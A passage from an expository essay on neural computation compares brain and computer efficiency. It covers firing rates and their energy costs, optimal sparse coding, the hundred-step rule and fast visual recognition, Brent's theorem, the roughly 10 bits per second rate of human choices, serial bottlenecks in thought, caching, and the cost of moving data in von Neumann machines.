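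Electrode recordings often give higher firing rates, partly because they miss quiet cells. Experimenters now insert probes without first looking for an active cell, but the software used to analyse the recordings still misses cells that rarely fire. A probe picks up spikes from many cells at once, and a program sorts them by shape to identify which cell each came from. According to *Optimal Localist and Distributed Coding of Spatiotemporal Spike Patterns Through STDP*, the program needs tens of spikes from a cell to recognise it, so a neuron that fires five times in a session doesn't appear in the results. *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques* reports that an electrode can detect about 100 neurons, but researchers usually identify fewer than ten. Experimenters also tend to choose the stimuli that make cells fire most, which raises the recorded rates further.

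Juxtacellular recording largely avoids the problem. The experimenter places a glass pipette against a single cell, whether or not it is firing, and can inject current to check that a silent cell is able to fire. *Sparse activity of identified dentate granule cells during spatial exploration* used this method in part of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, as rats explored. Of 190 recordings, 163 were from silent neurons.

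Most neurons in the cortex do fire, at least in mice. In a juxtacellular study of the region that handles touch from the whiskers, only 14 of 106 cells fired less than once in 100 seconds. From these data, *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* estimates that 15% of neurons in mouse sensory cortex are silent, 25% fire between 0.01 and 1 times a second, and 25% fire more than 10 times a second. This is good evidence against the idea that over 90% of cortical neurons are silent. The slower half of the recorded cells produced only about 4% of the spikes, so the average firing rate mostly reflects a busy minority and describes a typical cell poorly.

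The fitted distribution implies an average of about 7 spikes a second, more than 40 times Lennie's figure for people. Some of the difference is probably real. Lennie calculated that a human spike uses 3.3 times as much energy as a rat's, while human cortex uses a third as much glucose per gram as rat cortex, and sensory regions are among the most active in the cortex. Lennie's figure may also be too low. For human cortex, Carlsmith's range of 0.1 to 1 spike a second still fits the energy budget and most recordings from people.

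### Silence is cheap but not free

When a neuron is silent, no spike travels down its axon to release transmitter, so the thousands of cells downstream have nothing from it to process. This makes the brain's signalling event-driven. In a clocked chip, by contrast, a zero is still a value that the next circuit reads at the next tick. Zhou and colleagues point out that today's AI models typically process every input through every component at each step, even when little has changed. Designers of spiking chips try to avoid this.

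Event-driven signalling saves the most energy when the world is predictable. Neighbouring points in a natural scene tend to look alike, and most of them barely change from one moment to the next. Cells in the retina respond mainly to changes, so a steady scene produces fewer spikes than a moving one. Many neuroscientists think the cortex goes further, predicting its own input and passing on only the errors. This theory, called predictive coding, would explain some of the brain's energy savings, but the energy argument for sparse activity doesn't depend on it.

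A silent neuron still uses energy to maintain its resting potential. Sodium constantly leaks in through the membrane, much as current leaks through a transistor that is switched off, and pumps have to keep removing it. By Lennie's figures, this takes 8.6 × 10⁸ ATP molecules a second for each neuron, so a neuron uses slightly more energy in three seconds of rest than in one spike. Across the human cortex, maintaining resting potentials takes 38% of all energy (28% for neurons and 10% for glia), more than twice the share that goes to spikes.

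Other budgets give spikes a larger share. Jamadar, Behler and colleagues' *The metabolic costs of cognition* (2025) attributes about 70% of the energy used in grey matter, the tissue that contains the cell bodies and most of the synapses, to signalling and 20% to resting potentials. *The Energy Homeostasis Principle* gives a similar split for neurons that fire four times a second. The share depends heavily on the assumed firing rate, because rest uses a fixed amount of energy while signalling uses more with each spike. At Lennie's low rate, rest therefore takes the larger share.

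The energy the brain uses at rest mainly allows it to respond quickly. A cortical neuron receives input from thousands of others, and Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, note that some of these inputs are almost always active. They hold the cell's voltage just below the firing threshold, so a small extra signal can make it fire. Jamadar and colleagues add that if the brain's activity were much sparser, it would be slow to start a new task. Demanding mental work raises the brain's energy use by only about 5% over rest, so the brain uses most of the energy it needs to be able to think whether or not a person is concentrating.

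### The most information for the least energy

If spikes are expensive, how often should a neuron fire? Levy and Baxter (1996), in *Energy Efficient Neural Codes*, gave an answer that researchers still start from. Suppose that in each short interval a neuron either fires or stays silent, that silence costs 1 unit of energy and that a spike costs r units. If the neuron fires in a fraction p of the intervals, its average cost per interval is

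(1 − p) × 1 + p × r = 1 + (r − 1)p.

The most information it can convey per interval is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the signal is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is zero for a cell that never fires or always fires, because its next state is certain. It peaks at 1 bit when p is 50%, so a neuron with unlimited energy should be active half the time, while one that must save energy should maximise bits per unit of energy, H(p)/(1 + (r − 1)p). The same formula applies to a population at a single moment, where p is the fraction of cells that are active.

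When r = 100, a neuron at p = 50% conveys 1 bit using 50.5 units of energy, or 0.020 bits per unit. At p = 3.3%, it conveys 0.21 bits using 4.3 units, or 0.049 bits per unit, which is the highest ratio for any p. The neuron then conveys about a fifth of the information for less than a tenth of the energy.

Setting the derivative to zero gives a simple rule for the best p: p = (1 − p)ʳ. If silence has a probability of 0.967, a spike that costs 100 times as much should have a probability of 0.967¹⁰⁰, or about 0.033. *Metabolically Efficient Information Processing* extends this to signals with more than two values. In the absence of noise, the best code makes each symbol exponentially rarer as its cost rises, the pattern that physicists call a Boltzmann distribution. The rule gives these results for different costs:

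| Cost of a spike relative to silence (r) | Best active fraction | Bits per unit of energy at the best fraction | Bits per unit at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 38% | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 17% | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 3.3% | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.0076 | 0.0020 |

The best fraction of active cells depends on r, the ratio of the energy a cell uses when signalling to the energy it uses at rest, and r depends on what counts as a signal. Lennie compared 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds with resting for the same time, got a ratio above 100, and concluded that about 3% of cells should be active. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *The Relationship between Sparseness and Energy Consumption of Neural Networks*, concluded that the best fraction is 30 to 40%. They treated an active cell as one that fires only three or four times a second, left out the energy used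 by currents in the receiving neurons, and added the upkeep energy of ten glial cells to each neuron's total. The figure of ten comes from old textbooks, and Lennie's data show about one glial cell per neuron. With one, their method gives an active fraction of 20 to 23%, and including the missing currents would lower it further. Lennie's ratio is more believable for strong signals.

The time interval matters as well. A resting human neuron uses 8.6 × 10⁵ ATP molecules in a millisecond, so one spike uses about 2,800 times as much energy as a millisecond of silence. At the best p, a neuron then spikes in 0.22% of milliseconds, or about twice a second. Human cortical neurons seem to fire even less than this, so the formula explains why rates are low but does not predict the actual rate.

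The formula also leaves out noise. Real synapses are unreliable, but Levy and Baxter dealt with a noiseless population, as Barta and Kostal (2019) point out in *The effect of inhibition on rate code efficiency indicators*. Barta and Kostal simulated single neurons with noisy input and counted the energy the neurons used. Some types could produce a much wider range of firing rates than the ordinary type of cortical cell, which should help them to convey more information. But high rates used so much energy that the ordinary type was still generally the most efficient. The case for low rates therefore holds in a more realistic model, though the numbers differ.

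### How much one spike can convey

A rare event carries more information when it happens than a common one does, because it rules out more alternatives. A neuron that fires about once a second could fire in any of a thousand milliseconds. If each of those moments meant something different and there were no noise, each spike would carry about 11 bits. Real neurons fall well below this maximum because much of the variation in their timing is noise.

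A more realistic figure is about 2 bits per spike. In Sengupta and colleagues' computer models, spikes carried between 0.1 and 2.4 bits when the cell received only excitation or equal amounts of excitation and inhibition. With inhibition five times as strong, the cell fired less often, but each spike was more precisely timed and carried more information. The cell conveyed information at a similar overall rate while using less energy. These models included noise from the cell's ion channels but not from unreliable synapses, so real cells may convey less information.

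At 2 bits per spike, a human cortical neuron uses about 1.2 × 10⁹ ATP molecules per bit. It sends each bit to thousands of cells, however, so it uses about 140,000 ATP per successful delivery. Schreiber et al. (2002) cite a measurement of more than 100,000 ATP for passing one bit across a single synapse in a blowfly's retina. The two cells work quite differently, so the similarity may be partly luck, but it suggests that the human figure is at least reasonable.

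Most of the brain's capacity comes from combinations of cells. If exactly 3 neurons out of 100 are active, there are 161,700 ways to choose them, so the choice can convey 17 bits. If 50 are active, there are about 10²⁹ ways, which can convey 96 bits. Suppose an inactive neuron uses 1 unit of energy and an active one uses 100. The group with 3 active neurons then uses 397 units and the group with 50 uses 5,050, so the first group conveys less information in total but more than twice as much per unit of energy.

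A sparse group of neurons needs more cells to match the dense group. Sixteen active neurons out of 460 can form slightly more patterns than 50 out of 100, and the sparse group uses only about 40% of the energy. But the brain has to grow, house and maintain 4.6 times as many neurons, 444 of which are idle at any moment. This is the main drawback of sparse coding, which uses a small active fraction of cells to represent something. Sparse coding suits a brain because an idle neuron uses much less energy than an active one. If idle neurons used nearly as much, the extra cells would wipe out the saving.

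### Rates or timing

Neuroscientists have long disagreed about which features of a spike train matter to the receiving cells. In a rate code, the receiving cell responds to the number of spikes in some window, and their exact timing is noise. In a timing code, the moment of each spike carries part of the message. A slow neuron could convey more with a timing code, because spikes timed to the millisecond can form far more distinct messages than a spike count over a tenth of a second.

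Rate codes are plausible because many cells reliably fire more often for some stimuli than for others, and a receiving cell can add up spikes without relying on their exact timing. Rate codes can also use spikes efficiently. Treves, Panzeri and colleagues (1999) explain that for a fixed average number of spikes, a noiseless cell conveys the most information when its spike counts follow an exponential distribution, with many low counts and a few high ones. Some recorded cells come close to this distribution.

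But counting is slow if the cell rarely fires. A neuron that averages one spike a second produces none in about 90% of 100-millisecond windows. A person returning a tennis serve can't wait for several spikes from each cell, so a fast rate code has to count spikes across a population. Ten thousand similar neurons, each averaging one spike a second, together produce 10 spikes every millisecond, give or take 3. If they all double their rate, the count rises to 20, and a downstream circuit could detect the change within a millisecond or two. This method uses ten thousand cells to represent one quantity, and it works best if their random variations are independent, which is only partly true of neighbouring cells in the cortex.

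Timing codes need fewer cells but more precision. Some neurons are precise enough that their spikes repeat to within about a millisecond when the input repeats. *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* describes recordings from the auditory cortex in which sounds changed the intervals between a cell's spikes without an obvious change in its rate. A measure based only on rate would miss that information. It's harder to show that other neurons use it, because an experimenter can find a pattern that the brain ignores.

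Chiel and colleagues describe neurons in the brain's cognitive areas as mostly silent, signalling with short bursts or with spikes that several cells fire together. Bursts help signals get across unreliable synapses. If a synapse releases transmitter for only 20% of spikes, a single spike usually fails, but five in quick succession have a 67% chance of causing at least one release. The extra spikes use energy, so bursts make most sense for important messages.

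Precise timing is well established in some sensory circuits, and firing rates describe many other cells well enough, so the evidence doesn't support a single code for the whole brain. In either case, a low average firing rate is a poor measure of how quickly or how finely a group of neurons can signal.

### Would faster firing be better?

Slow firing saves energy but limits how much information a neuron can send per second. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* describes research on this trade-off, which the neuroscientist Zahid Padamsey summarised in 2023. A neuron can fire at up to about 500 Hz. It would send the most information per second at about 250 Hz, but it sends the most per ATP molecule below 10 Hz. The article gives an average firing rate of 4 Hz, which is the rate used in energy budgets for the rat brain and is probably too high for people. Even at 4 Hz,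 a neuron fires dozens of times more slowly than it would to send the most information per second.

Some neurons do fire fast. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* cites cells that reach 500 Hz or more, while granule cells, the cerebellum's most numerous neurons, average about 0.5 Hz. The fast cells suggest that low rates are not valuable in themselves, and that a high rate is worth the energy it uses in certain places. *Metabolically Efficient Information Processing* makes a similar distinction. An animal that needs information immediately should get as much as its power supply allows, while an animal that is exploring should get as much as it can for each unit of energy. The best firing rate is higher in the first case.

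Fewer spikes may be better for reasons besides energy. *Optimal Localist and Distributed Coding of Spatiotemporal Spike Patterns Through STDP* describes model neurons that learn to detect a pattern of precisely timed spikes. They pick it out more clearly when their input cells fire at lower rates, because fewer stray spikes arrive by chance. Sengupta and colleagues' models also convey about as much information with fewer spikes. But the strongly inhibited cells in those models did worse with weak signals, and the improvement came from more precise spikes, so a slower cell with imprecise spikes would have gained nothing.

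A code in which only 3% of cells are active can save energy and keep patterns distinct at any speed. If spikes took no energy and were a tenth as long, the brain could use the same sparse patterns and go through them ten times as fast. Its neurons fire rarely because spikes use a lot of energy, and sparse coding is a good way to work within that limit. Engineers who copy sparse coding can expect to save energy only where an active part of their chip uses much more than an idle one.

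## How parallel work makes up for slow steps, and where it cannot

Spikes use so much energy that the brain cannot speed up a calculation by making its neurons fire much faster. It has to finish in a few steps, doing a great deal at each one. In the early 1980s the computer scientist Jerome Feldman estimated how many steps it has.

### The hundred-step rule

A person can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs. At 5 milliseconds per step, the brain has time for only about a hundred steps in a row. Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987), in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, call this the hundred-step rule. The best AI programs of the day needed millions of steps for such tasks and were much less general.

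The rule challenged the psychology of the time, which borrowed many ideas from serial computers. In *Computational Constraints from Biology*, Feldman (1984) expressed "profound reservation" about theories that relied on central control and symbol manipulation, since nobody could say how neurons would carry them out. The psychologist David Rumelhart, who helped revive neural networks in the 1980s, applied the rule to memory retrieval and sentence comprehension, which also take about a second. He argued in *The Architecture of Mind* that a serial program running on neurons could finish only the simplest of these tasks in time, so the brain must use many neurons at once.

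Comparing the brain's hundred steps with the programs' millions makes the programs look a little worse than it should. The hundred includes only steps that must happen one after another, while the millions include every operation, many of which could have run at the same time on a different machine. A neuron also adds up thousands of inputs in one step, which a serial processor would have to add one by one.

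Feldman and colleagues use the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube, to show how a network can do so much in so few steps. People see one corner as nearest, then the view flips and a different corner looks nearest. The flip takes less than a second and changes the apparent depth of every line and corner together. Their model has 26 units and 138 links. Some units represent the orientation of a corner, others the relation between two corners, and two represent the two possible views of the whole cube. Units that belong to the same view raise each other's activity, while units that contradict each other lower it. At each step, every unit adds up its inputs and adjusts its activity, until all the units for one view are fully active and those for the other are inactive. If the network took 20 steps to settle, a serial computer would have to process 138 links 20 times, which is 2,760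 operations in a row.

### From the eye to the hand

It takes half a second to see a picture and say its name. Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, tried to time the seeing alone. They flashed unfamiliar photographs for 20 milliseconds each, and people had to respond only if a photograph contained an animal. People got about 94% of the photographs right.

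Electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity during the task. About 150 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the voltage over the front of the head became more negative if the picture had no animal. The brain must have begun to treat the two kinds of picture differently by then, so Thorpe and colleagues concluded that the visual processing takes less than 150 milliseconds.

In that time the signal passes through several stages. Light changes the voltage of the eye's photoreceptors, and two or three synapses later the signal reaches the cells whose axons form the optic nerve. If the eye is following a tennis ball, parallel circuits in the retina have computed the ball's position, direction and speed by this point, according to Nautilus. The optic nerve carries the signal to a relay in the thalamus, deep in the brain, and from there it goes to the primary visual cortex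 (V1), where most cells respond to simple features such as edges at a particular angle. It then passes through areas V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex. Cells there respond to whole objects and distinguish one face from another, though they are "only a few synapses" beyond V1, according to *Animal Detection in Natural Images*.

In monkeys, inferotemporal cells respond within about 100 milliseconds of a picture appearing, according to *The power of the feed-forward sweep*. The signal then has to reach the frontal and motor areas, travel down the spinal cord and contract a muscle. The earliest reliable hand responses come at about 260 milliseconds. *Opinion on the event-related potential signature of automatic detection of violated regularity* notes that this includes the time to decide, prepare the movement and make it. Eye movements are quicker, and start in the right direction after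 about 120 milliseconds when people only have to look towards the picture with the animal.

A visual signal crosses about ten synapses in sequence: three in the retina, one in the thalamus and one or two in each of four cortical areas. If this takes 100 to 150 milliseconds altogether, each step takes 10 to 15, two or three times Feldman's figure of 5. At that pace, half a second allows only 30 to 50 steps, so the hundred-step rule sets the limit too high.

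A neuron firing at 100 spikes a second, which is fast for the cortex, produces one spike every 10 milliseconds. Each stage therefore has to pass on its result after roughly one spike per cell, with almost no time for signals to loop back to earlier stages. Thorpe's group drew this conclusion in the *Proceedings of the Jacques Monod Conference* and tested whether such processing could work by simulating a network in which each neuron fired at most once and signals only went forward. The network could locate faces in ordinary photographs. This shows that one spike per cell can be enough for such a task, but not that the brain does it this way.

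An experiment with masks also suggests that each stage is quick. A mask is a second image that replaces the first and disrupts its processing. In *The time course of visual processing*, accuracy on the animal task rose as the gap between picture and mask grew, but levelled off at 40 to 60 milliseconds. By then, the early stages had evidently received most of the information they required and could begin processing something else.

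The 150-millisecond figure may not reflect recognition, because photographs of animals differ from other photographs in colour and texture, and the electrodes might have picked up those differences instead. *The power of the feed-forward sweep* describes a control for this, in which people looked for animals in one block of trials and for vehicles in the next, so that the same kind of picture was sometimes a target and sometimes not. Brain activity still differed between targets and non-targets, starting at about 150 milliseconds, so differences between the pictures don't fully explain the result.

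A stronger objection is that people in these experiments know in advance what to look for. *Top-down modulation of visual processing and knowledge after 250 ms* argues that this prepares the visual system to detect a few useful features, and that a match can trigger a movement before the person has recognised the object. The fastest eye movements may depend on V4 and bypass the inferotemporal cortex. So 150 milliseconds is probably the time it takes to detect something a person is looking for, and full recognition takes longer. But people can name a picture they weren't expecting within about half a second, which is still only enough time for a few dozen steps.

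### Work and depth

To work out how much a large number of slow parts can do in a few dozen steps, suppose a task takes W operations in total and has a serial depth of D. If P processors each do one operation per step, how many steps, T, does the task take?

P processors can do at most P operations in a step, so T is at least W/P. The longest chain of dependent operations needs D steps however many processors there are, so T is also at least D. To find an upper limit, sort the operations into D layers, so that each operation needs results only from earlier layers. A layer with w operations takes w/P steps, rounded up to a whole number, which is less than w/P + 1. Adding up all D layers gives at most W/P + D. So

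max(W/P, D) ≤ T ≤ W/P + D.

This result is called Brent's theorem. The upper limit is never more than twice the lower one, so W, D and P determine the time to within a factor of two.

Take a task with W = 10¹² operations. A single processor that does 10⁹ operations a second needs 1,000 seconds, whatever the depth. Now give the task to 10¹¹ units that each do 100 operations a second, an idealised brain. W/P is 10 steps. If D is also 10, the task takes at most 20 steps, or 0.2 seconds. If D is 10⁶, the task takes a million steps, or 10,000 seconds, which is nearly three hours. The last column of the table adds a chip with 10⁴ units that each do 10⁹ operations a second, roughly like a graphics processor:

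| Serial depth | One processor, 10⁹ steps per second | 10¹¹ units, 100 steps per second | 10⁴ units, 10⁹ steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 s | 0.1 to 0.2 s | 0.1 s |
| 1,000 | 1,000 s | 10 s | 0.1 s |
| 100,000 | 1,000 s | 1,000 s | 0.1 s |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 s | 10,000 s | 0.1 s |

The idealised brain and the chip can both perform 10¹³ operations a second. On a shallow task they finish at about the same time, so the brain's slow parts hardly matter. At a depth of a million, the chip finishes 100,000 times sooner. The idealised brain finishes before a single fast processor as long as the depth is below 100,000.

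A real brain would do worse than the idealised one. The theorem assumes that any unit can do any operation and that results travel between units instantly. Neurons have more or less fixed connections, so the brain can't switch the visual cortex to arithmetic when it has a sum to do. And the average neuron fires about once a second or less, not 100 times.

The number of neurons also limits how much a brain can do in parallel. Feldman and colleagues give the example of finding straight lines in an image. The simplest parallel method has a separate unit for every line that joins two points on the retina. About a million fibres leave each eye, and counting each as one point gives 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, several times the number of neurons in the brain. They conclude that no visual method can need N² units, where N is the number of points. The brain therefore has to reuse neurons, and do some of the work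 in sequence rather than all at once.

Vision suits a brain because many of its operations can run at the same time and few must run in sequence. V1 can detect edges at every point of the image simultaneously, and the brain can recognise an object after about ten stages. Long arithmetic, at least the way people do it, requires many sequential steps. To multiply two three-digit numbers mentally, a person works out nine single-digit products one after another and adds them up with carries, while trying to remember the earlier results.

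The theorem explains only part of this difficulty. The nine products don't depend on each other, and a processor's multiplying circuits work them out at the same time. Multiplication can be done in fairly few successive steps, but people take many because they seem unable to do several sums at once.

Other calculations require many steps in sequence, whether a brain or a computer does them. One example is to square a number, divide the result by a large fixed number, keep the remainder, and repeat the process on that remainder, for a million rounds in all. Nobody has found a way to skip rounds or share them among several processors without knowing the factors of the fixed number. A person taking ten seconds per round would need almost four months without a break. A single processor core would finish in about a second, even if the numbers were hundreds of digits long.

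Noise also limits long chains of steps. Most quantities in the nervous system are precise to about 1 part in 100 at best, according to Nautilus, but averaging 100 neurons that carry the same information improves this to about 1 in 1,000. Extra neurons can therefore make up for imprecise parts as well as slow ones. But errors accumulate along a chain. If each step adds an independent error of 1%, the total error is about 10% after 100 steps and 100% after 10,000. People avoid this in arithmetic by using digits, because a badly written 7 can still be read as a 7, but they then have to work through the calculation symbol by symbol.

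### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated the brain's speed from how much information people convey or take in per second when working as fast as they can, and found it very slow. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options, so 10 bits is a choice among about 1,000.

A good typist copies 120 words a minute, or 2 a second. At 5 characters a word, that makes 10 keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit on average, so the typist's rate is

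2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

Typists rely on this predictability, and they slow down sharply when they copy random letters. The calculation ignores how hard the typist hits each key, because that doesn't change the text. Meister told The Transmitter that the figure means the typist could produce any one of about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second.

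Zheng and Meister used blindfolded speedcubing to check whether the fingers are the slow part. The competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. In a recent world record of 12.78 seconds, the competitor spent about 5.5 seconds studying the cube. A cube has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, or about 2⁶⁵ (the paper prints 10¹⁶, but its figure of 65 bits is right), so the competitor took in information at 11.8 bits per second. Competitors usually spend about as long studying the cube as turning it, so their hands don't seem to be holding them back.

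Other activities give similar rates, though not identical ones:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 5 |
| Pressing the right key when a light comes on | 5 |
| Typing | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading | 28–45 |
| Speaking | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The figure of 10 is therefore a round number for a range of about 5 to 50. Some of the high values are probably too high. The reading rate assumes 28 to 45 characters a second, but *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives an average reading speed for non-fiction of 238 words a minute, or about 20 characters a second. The speech rate leaves in much of the predictability that the typing rate removes. At the 1 bit per character used for typing, speech comes to about 13 bits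 per second.

The senses take in far more. Zheng and Meister calculate that one cone, the type of photoreceptor that people use in daylight, can send about 270 bits per second. Each eye has about 6 million cones, which together can send 1.6 × 10⁹ bits per second. Rounding this to 10⁹ and dividing by 10 gives a ratio of 10⁸, which they call the sifting number. They suspect it may be the largest unexplained number in brain science.

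The ratio depends on where one measures the input. The figure for the cones is the most they could send if each received its own rapidly changing signal, but in an ordinary scene neighbouring cones send almost the same signal. The optic nerve has about a million axons, and if each sent 50 spikes a second at 2 bits per spike, the total would be 10⁸ bits per second. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate of 10⁷, scaled up from recordings of the guinea pig retina. Measured at the optic nerve, the ratio is still 10⁶ or 10⁷.

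The brain can do a lot of computing and still have a low rate of output. The yes-or-no answer to whether a photograph contains an animal carries at most 1 bit, but the brain has to process the whole photograph to get it. A computer that tests whether a thousand-digit number is prime also does a great deal of work to produce a single bit. The figure of 10 bits per second measures how quickly people make choices and gives no estimate of W, the total number of operations.

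### Objections to the low figure

Champions at memory contests take in only 5 to 18 bits per second. Zheng and Meister cite this against the claim that some people have photographic memories and can take in a page at a glance, since such people would win every contest. The strongest evidence for a higher rate is a 1970 report of one woman who could memorise a pattern of 10,000 random dots in two minutes, or roughly 100 bits per second. Nobody seems to have repeated the finding. If it were correct, it would reduce a ratio of 10⁸ to 10⁷.

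People also have a largely illusory sense of seeing a whole scene in rich detail. Sharp vision covers only a few degrees around the centre of gaze, and the rest seems sharp because it becomes sharp whenever a person looks at it. Zheng and Meister suggest testing this by asking dinner guests to close their eyes and describe the room.

A more serious objection is that a person might unconsciously take in a great deal without being able to report it, and the brain might use it to tune its circuits. Zheng and Meister discuss kittens whose visual cortex reorganised because they grew up in an enclosure with only vertical stripes. The kittens saw edges at orientations within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. Learning that fact perfectly takes log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. Zheng and Meister argue that other statistics of natural scenes are also simple and are the same across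 the visual field, so the brain needs to learn them only once.

This is a good reply to the idea that the brain stores large amounts of unconscious visual information, but it has little bearing on information the brain uses immediately and then discards. Movement control is the clearest case. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025). In a published comment reported by Xie and Alanwar, Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski argue that movement control involves most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information.

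Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, shows why the two sides get such different answers. Someone who turns one face of a Rubik's cube makes a single choice, and Zheng and Meister count only that choice. But to carry it out, the person has to steady the grip, coordinate dozens of muscles and correct the movement by touch and sight. Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has an interest in high figures, puts the information needed to coordinate the joints at 465 bits per second, which is still only about 50 times the typist's rate.

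The critics are probably right that 10 bits per second is too low for the whole nervous system, but the figure has held up well as an estimate of how fast people make deliberate choices. Jiang adds that all the measurements come from people acting through their bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans inside the brain that never reaches the muscles, though nobody has found one.

### One thought at a time

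The visual system shows what the brain can do in parallel. The primary visual cortex (V1) has about 10,000 modules of about 100,000 neurons each, and they all analyse their own small patches of the image at the same time. The brain doesn't handle choices this way. If a person has to respond to two signals in quick succession, the second response is late, as though it had to wait for the first to clear. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period.

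Zheng and Meister give two examples of people attending to one thing at a time. A guest at a party can pick out and follow one conversation but not all of them, although the ears receive them all. A chess player could gain a lot by exploring a hundred lines of play at once, yet even grandmasters consider one move at a time. Meister told Scientific American that a thousand simultaneous thoughts, each at 10 bits per second, would make the gap between input and output much smaller. The ratio would fall from 10⁸ to 10⁵.

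A shortage of neurons doesn't explain the bottleneck. Zheng and Meister cite a realistic simulation of simple decision-making that needed only 2,000 neurons, and hundreds of copies would fit into a square millimetre of cortex. A fruit fly flies, navigates, fights and courts with fewer than 200,000 neurons. The human prefrontal cortex, heavily involved in planning and choice, has about a billion, roughly 5,000 times as many. Its cells and circuits look much like those of V1, so it isn't obvious why V1 should do 10,000 things at once and the prefrontal cortex only a few.

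Zheng and Meister tentatively propose an evolutionary explanation. The first nervous systems steered an animal towards food, and an animal can be in only one place and move in only one direction at a time. Abstract thought may use circuits that evolved to choose a single path. Memory champions do often remember a list by imagining a walk and placing the items along the route. But Zheng and Meister admit that this wouldn't explain how the brain's wiring produces the limit, and no other proposal has convinced them.

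In the terms of Brent's theorem, a person thinking deliberately has P close to 1 and a very slow step, though each step still involves a lot of parallel work. A grandmaster who looks at one possible position recognises its strengths and dangers almost immediately, much as other people recognise a face. Deliberate thought seems to be a slow series of these parallel steps, and having more neurons improves each step without reducing the number of steps.

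The brain's organisation makes up for its slow parts very well in perception and movement, but not in deliberate thought. There, the brain works on one thing at a time even though it has billions of neurons available, so its organisation adds to the delay.

### Stored answers or real computation

One way people manage to think with so few steps in a row is by remembering earlier results, which programmers call caching. A child who doesn't know 7 × 8 can add up seven eights, which takes six additions in a row. An adult remembers 56 from work done years earlier.

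Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *Cached Thoughts* (2007) that the brain must constantly store results and look them up instead of recalculating them. A programmer who needed real-time results from a hundred billion processors running at 100 Hz would do the same wherever possible. Neurons are also good at recognition and association, which resemble looking things up. He guessed that "the actual majority of human cognition consists of cache lookups". He later suggested that the brain's parallelism mostly makes up for its serial slowness, and that a well-designed computer cluster of moderate size could therefore think much faster than a person, even with less total computing power than the brain.

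One reader replied that the brain's parallelism is real computation, more like what a graphics processor does than a search through stored results. The brain has to process new sights and sounds continuously, and it has no separate memory to fetch ready-made answers from.

The brain couldn't recognise what it sees by looking it up in a table of stored images, because there are far too many possible images. Even a grid of 20 by 20 dots, each black or white, has 2⁴⁰⁰ or about 10¹²⁰ patterns, and the brain has at most about 10¹⁵ synapses. People in Thorpe and colleagues' experiment also sorted photographs that they had never seen. Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues (2001), in *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization*, tested whether familiarity helps. After practising with one set of photographs for three weeks, people sorted completely new ones just as fast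 as the familiar ones. If the brain had stored an answer for each familiar photograph and worked out the rest, people should have sorted the familiar ones faster.

Caching what animals look like in general would still leave the brain with most of the computation needed to recognise one. A dog can be near or far, in sun or shade, and facing any direction, so the brain has to extract features that stay the same across all these changes before it can find the closest match.

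The difference between looking up and computing is also less clear in a neural network than in an ordinary computer. Rumelhart stresses that all of a network's long-term knowledge is in its connections, and the same connections carry out the processing. When a signal passes through them, retrieving what the network has learned and calculating a result are a single operation. It makes more sense to ask how much an answer depends on previous exposure to the same case than whether it was looked up or computed.

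Experiments can measure how much a skill relies on stored answers. Looking up an answer should take about the same time for a hard problem as for an easy one, while the time to work it out should increase with the number of steps. Stored answers should also help little when the problem changes slightly. Someone who knows the multiplication table could try multiplying in base eight, where 7 × 5 is 43. The method is the same, but most people would become slow and make mistakes, which suggests that their skill in base ten depends heavily on memory. Chess gives similar evidence. Xie and Alanwar note that masters remember positions as familiar groups of pieces, which novices haven't learned.

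Caching therefore seems to be a good explanation for much of practised thought but a poor one for perception, so it can explain only some of the brain's parallelism. Xie and Alanwar report that about half of the human cortex serves the senses and movement, with 27% for vision alone, and those areas constantly handle new input.

Yudkowsky's claim about computers needs a different test. If the brain works in parallel mostly to compensate for slow neurons, a program on fast serial hardware should be able to match people with far fewer operations in total. Nobody has managed this for object recognition. The programs that caught up with people were neural networks that do a lot of arithmetic in a few layers. AlexNet, which made the approach popular in 2012, has 650,000 artificial neurons in eight layers, about as many layers as there are synapses between the eye and the inferotemporal cortex.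 A serial program with far fewer operations may exist, but computer vision researchers didn't find one in the decades before AlexNet.

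## How wiring and local memory cut the cost of moving data

When most computers run a neural network like AlexNet, bringing two numbers to the circuit that multiplies them takes far more energy than the multiplication. The brain avoids part of this energy use because its connection strengths stay where they are stored, though its signals still have to travel.

### Memory in one place, arithmetic in another

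Von Neumann's EDVAC design put the arithmetic circuits in one part of the machine and the memory in another, and nearly every computer since has done the same. To add two numbers, the processor sends their addresses to the memory, waits for the numbers to arrive, adds them and sends the result back. The instruction to add also comes from memory. In the early decades, fetching and arithmetic took comparable amounts of energy. Smaller transistors then greatly reduced the energy needed for arithmetic, while the energy needed to send data along wires fell far more slowly.

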